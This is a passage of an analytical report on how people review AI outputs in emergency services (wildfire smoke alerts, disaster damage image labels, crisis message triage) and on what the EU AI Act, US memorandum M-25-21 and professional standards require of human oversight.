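Faster detection may bring more work for reviewers. UC San Diego reports that preliminary work with Microsoft detected fires up to 10 to 30 minutes earlier than the existing platform. Mori (2026) writes in *The first five minutes*, an article published by Microsoft, that the system can now be as much as 2.5 hours ahead of the first 911 call. Young plumes are faint, and a more sensitive setting to catch them would raise more false alarms, as in the threshold study of two fire detectors. CAL FIRE would need to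 track rejected alerts as well as minutes gained to know whether faster detection was worthwhile.

### Damage images

A crew can usually find out within an hour whether a smoke alert was right. Labels on damage images are harder to check because a photo may show only one side of a building and nothing of the interior.

In *DisasterVLG*, Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues (2026) describe how people checked AI labels on disaster photos taken from the ground. They built the collection to train and test models, rather than for use in a live emergency. They gathered over 7 million images posted on Twitter/X between 2018 and 2023. After they removed about 2 million exact or near copies, an AI model kept 1.2 million of the remaining 5 million as relevant to a disaster. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a caption for each and recorded the likely type of disaster, the visible evidence and anything uncertain, such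 as whether machinery beside a damaged building was demolishing it or clearing debris.

A second AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked GPT-5's work for a test set of 38,000 images and proposed corrections. People inspected 2% to 5% of the corrections. Of those they inspected, about 70% of the major corrections were valid, compared with fewer than 20% of the moderate ones, so Diba and colleagues accepted all the major corrections and rejected the rest. This saved a great deal of human work, but it also meant accepting some invalid major corrections (about 30%, if the sample was typical) and rejecting some valid moderate ones.

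Two experts then independently judged 1,500 of the images, and a third settled their disagreements:

| What the experts judged | Agreement between the two | Needed a minor change |
|---|---|---|
| Type of disaster | 98% | 0.9% |
| Claims in the caption | 96% | 1.3% |
| Answers to questions about the image | 95% | 2.1% |

Agreement was high partly because the task was easy. Most people can tell a flood from a wildfire, but two engineers may well disagree on whether a cracked wall is "minor" or "major" damage. The experts were also judging labels the AI had already supplied, which may have drawn both towards the same answer. Half of the 1,500 images were chosen from images with an accepted correction, so calculating an error rate for the whole test set requires weighting the two halves.

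The experts' checks provide little evidence about the first filter because they covered only photos that the AI had kept, not the 3.8 million it discarded. Auditing a random sample of the discarded photos would show roughly how many were useful.

A good result on this test set also doesn't guarantee good labels in the next disaster. Diba and colleagues drew their test images from 75 countries, but from the same collection as the training images, so photos of one hurricane may be in both sets. The study cited in *HASTE* found that models trained on past disasters lost accuracy on a new one. An agency can check for this by having inspectors grade a few hundred buildings on the first day and comparing their grades with the AI's.

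**Images from above** also miss signs of damage that are visible up close, as Diba and colleagues point out. A house with a flooded ground floor can look untouched from a drone, and a reviewer who sees the same image as the AI will make the same mistake. Photos from the street would help more than a second review of the drone image.

Suppose the county photographs 2,000 houses from the air after its storm. At 30 seconds per house, four reviewers would need just over four hours to check them all. A search team can't wait that long, so the county should immediately give the team the AI's list of collapsed houses, marked as unchecked, and have reviewers start with the houses where people may be trapped. The grants office can wait for the full check, and should send inspectors mainly to houses near the border between two grades, where a small error changes the payment.

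### Crisis messages

When researchers introduced AIDR in 2014, its classifier depended on labels that people added during each disaster. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (Lei, Dong and colleagues, 2025) surveys two generations of language models. Developers usually had to train older models such as BERT further on labelled messages, but newer models can sort messages from written instructions, with few examples or none. Molek and colleagues gave their seven small models the instructions that human labellers had once received. A service can therefore begin sorting in the first hour of a disaster, and its staff can spend their time writing clear categories and checking the results.

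Checking can still be a lot of work. One of the seven models, Gemma2, found 82% of the tweets with urgent requests, but only 9% of the tweets it labelled as urgent requests actually were. At those rates, reviewers of a stream with 1,651 urgent requests would have to read about 15,000 tweets. About 1,350 would be real requests, and the model would have missed another 300. At ten seconds per tweet, one person would need about 42 hours.

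To shorten the list, the service could apply the content rule that Molek and colleagues tested, and choose how many of the six useful details a tweet needs before it reaches a person. Reference scores from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, show how much depends on that choice:

| Kind of tweet | All | At least four details | At least three details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent requests | 1,651 | 18 | 159 |
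| Injured or dead people | 4,236 | 382 | 2,829 |
| Damaged infrastructure | 6,045 | 377 | 1,600 |

Lowering the threshold from four details to three gives reviewers about six times as many tweets to read, 4,588 instead of 777. Tweets that describe a disaster are also more likely to reach a reviewer than tweets that ask for help. With a threshold of three, reviewers see 67% of the tweets about casualties but only 10% of the urgent requests. A service could set a lower threshold for requests, or send reviewers every request that mentions a trapped person.

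Only one researcher checked the reference scores, by scoring 60 tweets. GPT-4o agreed with 356 of that person's 360 answers. This agreement is reassuring about clear cases, but 60 tweets are too few to include many unusual ones, and a second person might have read some of them differently.

Lei and colleagues describe other methods that could help reviewers. Some models pick out the words that support a label, so a reviewer can check those first. Basit and co-authors used one model to classify a post's text and another to classify its image, and their system treated the post as uninformative if the two disagreed. An emergency service should send such a post to a person instead, because a photo of an ordinary street with the words "water coming up fast, kids upstairs" might be an urgent call for help.

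Language models can also summarise thousands of posts in a paragraph. A reviewer can check each sentence against the posts it is based on, but cannot tell from the summary alone whether it left out a request for help. Reading a random sample of the omitted posts would show how often that happens.

### Which review suits which use?

| | Smoke alerts | Damage images | Crisis messages |
|---|---|---|---|
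| Time for a check | Minutes | Hours for a search, days for a grant | Minutes for a rescue, hours for an overview |
| Volume | Perhaps 100 alerts a day across California in 2023 | One label per building | Thousands of flagged posts |
| Cost of a false alarm | Crews leave their stations | A wasted search or inspection | Reading time, or a wasted rescue trip |
| Cost of a miss | The fire grows until someone calls | A person stays trapped, or a family gets no grant | A request for help goes unread |
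| Feedback | Fast: crews find a fire or don't | Slow: inspectors visit later | Poor: few senders report what happened |

A human review gate suits **smoke alerts** because there are few of them and responding is expensive. People can reject false alarms quickly, so the service can also use a sensitive detector. The gate needs a default action in case nobody answers an alert at night before it times out. Sending one engine to look would be a reasonable compromise between ignoring the alert and sending 60 firefighters.

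Holding the labels on **damage images** until someone reviews them would delay the search, and most wrong labels do no harm if someone corrects them before the agency acts on them. The agency can release provisional labels and review the most consequential ones first. Inspectors' findings arrive too late for the search but in time to correct the remaining damage grades and the payments.

**Crisis messages** are too numerous for a person to check each one before anyone acts on it, and too poorly documented for the AI to learn much from outcomes. Merging duplicates and ranking the rest saves the most reading, and random audits of rejected posts are the main protection against missed messages. A second reviewer has no more information than the first about a vague post such as "please help", so someone should reply and ask where the sender is. The answer can make the message usable for a crew,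 and it gives the service a confirmed label.

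## What do laws and official rules require?

From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of software that sorts emergency calls. In the United States, a 2025 memorandum sets similar duties for federal agencies but doesn't bind the local centres that answer 911 calls. Neither document sets a minimum review rate.

### Which systems does the AI Act cover?

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Apart from its outright bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists by use in Annex III. Point 5(d) of that annex covers AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services, sets priorities for dispatch or triages emergency patients.

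The European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidelines for comment on May 19, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) includes these examples:

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Software that rates the urgency of calls to 112, the European emergency number, and routes responders | Yes |
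| Assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency while a call taker handles the call | Yes |
| Tool that flags life-threatening calls in the waiting queue | Yes |
| Wildfire software that dispatches crews or clearly recommends where to station them | Yes |
| Transcription that picks out keywords but doesn't rate the call | No |
| General disaster forecasting with no link to dispatch | No |
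| Weather-risk analysis that analysts and a commander confirm before they position crews | Exempt |

An assistant remains high-risk even if a call taker makes every decision, so software like Seattle's, which suggests a nurse instead of an ambulance, would probably count. In the last row, however, human confirmation helps to exempt the system because the Commission treats its output as preparation for a person's assessment. The distinction is slight, since a supplier could describe the same ranking of fire stations as a "clear recommendation" or as "preparatory intelligence", and only the first description would bring the high-risk duties.

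A centre should test its transcription even if the law doesn't require it, because a transcription error can cause a wrong rating later. Leaving transcription out of the law is understandable, since a transcript doesn't rate anything.

Smoke cameras fall under point 5(d) only if their specific purpose is to decide when or where to send responders. A system that sends a fire engine automatically would therefore be covered, but one that alerts staff, who then check the image, may not be. The draft gives no example of an AI that answers a non-emergency line and must detect when a caller mentions chest pain. Passing such a call to staff looks like classifying an emergency call, but the caller didn't dial an emergency number. The European Commission notes that its examples are not exhaustive.

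The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) will not be binding even in their final form. They acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

### When do the duties start?

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Older guides, including the European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, still give 2026.

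Many centres will have longer than that:

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New Annex III system | December 2, 2027 |
| System that is high-risk because it is a medical device | August 2, 2028 |
| Older system made for public authorities, with no significant design change | August 2, 2030 |
| Older system made only for private users, with no significant design change | No date |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the Act as taking full effect in 2028, which reflects the medical-device date. The last row could matter where private companies run ambulance dispatch.

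Whether an older system qualifies for the grace period depends on when the supplier first put that type and model on the market, not when a particular centre bought it. A public call centre could therefore buy an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 and have until August 2030 to comply. A significant redesign would end the grace period early, which gives suppliers a reason to delay improvements.

Organisations that supply or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", though since July 2026 the Act has stated that they needn't guarantee any particular level of it. A call centre could meet this duty with a short course on the errors its AI makes.

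### What does Article 14 require?

Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. As adopted in 2024, it obliges the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The system must enable those people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- stay aware of automation bias,
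- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse that output, and
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

In a dispatch room, the duty to allow overrides would rule out software that marks a call as routine and locks the label. The duty to allow a safe stop means the centre needs a way to work without the AI, because switching it off during a storm isn't safe if nobody can sort calls by hand.

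Article 14 lets reviewers change a label but doesn't require anyone to check every label. The county's selective review, which leaves 80% of reports unchecked, could comply if the risks justified it. The Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, before anyone acts on it, but it sets no minimum number of reviewers for emergency calls.

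The explanatory recitals of the 2026 amendment mention no general change to Article 14. However, the amendment lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14, for systems that are high-risk because of product law, such as medical devices, if the product rules give equal or better protection.

### What must US federal agencies do?

The memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, sets the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Vought issued it as director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It applies mainly to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions in the safety-critical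 functions of emergency services.

For such systems, an agency must

1. test the AI before using it,
2. complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who didn't help develop the AI,
3. monitor its performance and any harm,
4. train and assess the people who operate it,
5. provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable,
6. offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, and
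7. invite feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document these practices. If a use doesn't comply, the agency has to stop it safely. This requirement applies to a missing test or assessment as well as to a proven failure.

Agencies can avoid these requirements in several ways. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a required practice if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. An agency can also determine in writing that a presumed high-impact system doesn't meet the definition, for example because a person's judgement is the real basis for the decision. Agencies must publish summaries of these determinations and waivers, as far as the law and government policy allow, so outsiders can check how often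 agencies use them.

Vought accepts that some safety systems have to act before a person can approve the action, but the agency using them must still decide what oversight is appropriate. ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system, has to act this quickly, but much of it may fall outside Vought's memorandum, which doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people. The memorandum would more clearly apply to the Federal Emergency Management Agency if that agency based urgent searches on AI damage grades.

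### Do any US rules reach local call centres?

The memorandum covers AI that federal executive agencies use, or that others use on their behalf. A county or city 911 centre is not a federal agency, so neither the invented storm county nor Seattle has to follow it. It would cover a dispatch centre that a federal agency runs, for example in a national park.

Binding rules for local centres normally come from the state, county or city. State laws on government AI differ and change often, so a centre has to check whether its state requires human review, and whether the law covers local governments or only state agencies.

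Professional standards come closer to setting a review rate. In 2015, APCO and the National Emergency Number Association published a quality-assurance standard that calls for centres to review at least 2% of calls, or a realistic share if their call volume makes 2% impractical. The standard is voluntary unless an authority adopts it. It is meant for checking call takers' work, but a centre could extend it to AI. In Snohomish County, 2% of the 87,553 calls listed under the AI in 2025 would be about 1,750 recordings. If reviewers found 18 missed emergencies among them, the centre could estimate that the AI had missed between about 570 and 1,420 that year.

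### What do the rules leave open?

| Question | AI Act, for emergency calls | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases must a person review? | No number | No number; oversight must be "suitable" |
| How quickly? | No time limit | No time limit for live cases |
| Who reviews them? | People with competence, training, authority and support | Trained operators |
| Which review figures must the user publish? | None specified | None specified |

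Some of this flexibility is sensible. A fixed review rate of 50% would be far too low for an AI that proposes public warnings and impossible to meet for one that sorts thousands of crisis messages. No single time limit would suit both emergency calls and damage grants.

The missing figures are harder to justify, because an agency can report its override, timeout and capture rates under any arrangement. Without these rates, an inspector can confirm that dispatchers have an override button but can't tell whether they use it well.

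The EU could still fill this gap. The Commission must publish guidance by September 2, 2027, on how suppliers should monitor high-risk systems after sale, with a template for their monitoring plans. It could include review figures in the template, but the EU has made the template voluntary and withdrawn the Commission's power to impose a binding one.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some let officials overrule the algorithm, and some require the human contribution to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of these policies assume people can check the algorithm's advice, and that the evidence suggests they can't. People follow bad advice, reject good advice and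 have trouble telling the two apart.

According to Green, such a policy can then do harm as well as fail to help. An agency that couldn't justify letting a faulty algorithm decide alone can adopt it by assigning a person to oversee it. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the supplier and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

Emergency services offer some support for this. Article 14 relies partly on awareness of automation bias, yet wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. In the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers' overrides made their choices worse on average. Seattle relies on its dispatchers to reject wrong prompts, although it hasn't completed a public evaluation of the system. The exemptions raise the same concern, because under the Commission's draft, confirmation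 by analysts can help exempt a wildfire tool from the high-risk duties without anyone having to show first that the analysts would notice a mistake.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that reviewers often have information the AI lacks. In much of the research on people and algorithms, both have the same facts, as when a judge sees a risk score based on a defendant's file. But a dispatcher can ask another question, and camera staff can turn the camera. People may also recognise a failure that no designer foresaw, such as a model that labels every call from one suburb as a duplicate, and removing the reviewer would leave such failures in place. Besides Article 14, the Act has requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management, so a supplier can't lawfully sell an inaccurate system just because a person will check it.

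This reply is convincing when reviewers have new information and time to use it, but weak when a reviewer has ten seconds to read the same faulty transcript as the AI. It also isn't a reason to skip testing reviewers, and Green doesn't propose removing them. He wants agencies to justify the algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval before adopting the algorithm.

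### What evidence could a regulator demand?

Before approval, a regulator could ask for a comparison of the AI alone, staff alone, and staff with the AI on the same cases at a realistic pace. The results should list missed emergencies and false alarms separately. If staff with the AI miss more emergencies than the AI alone, the agency would have to redesign the review or explain what else the review achieves.

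The comparison should include known AI errors. For a regulator to be reasonably sure that reviewers correct at least 70% of them, reviewers would need to correct about 80 out of 100 in the test, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. If they corrected only 70, the true rate could be about 60%. Some of the test should take place with a full queue, because results from a quiet afternoon wouldn't justify relying on the same reviewers during a storm.

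After approval, the agency could report its review figures and the results of independent random audits, separating calm days from surges. A small centre may have too few errors to measure, but ten centres with the same software and similar review rules could pool their audits.

The regulator should also decide in advance what happens if the results are poor. It could require more staff, narrow the AI's task or suspend use of the AI. M-25-21 already requires federal agencies to stop high-impact uses that don't follow its minimum practices. The regulator could apply the same sanction to an agency that can't show that its reviewers catch errors.

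Article 14 may already give European regulators a basis for demanding such evidence, because it requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". A court could decide that an override button and a training certificate are enough, or it could require the supplier to show that reviewers can find errors under working conditions. Requiring suppliers to show this would answer much of Green's objection, but it would not meet his demand for public approval.
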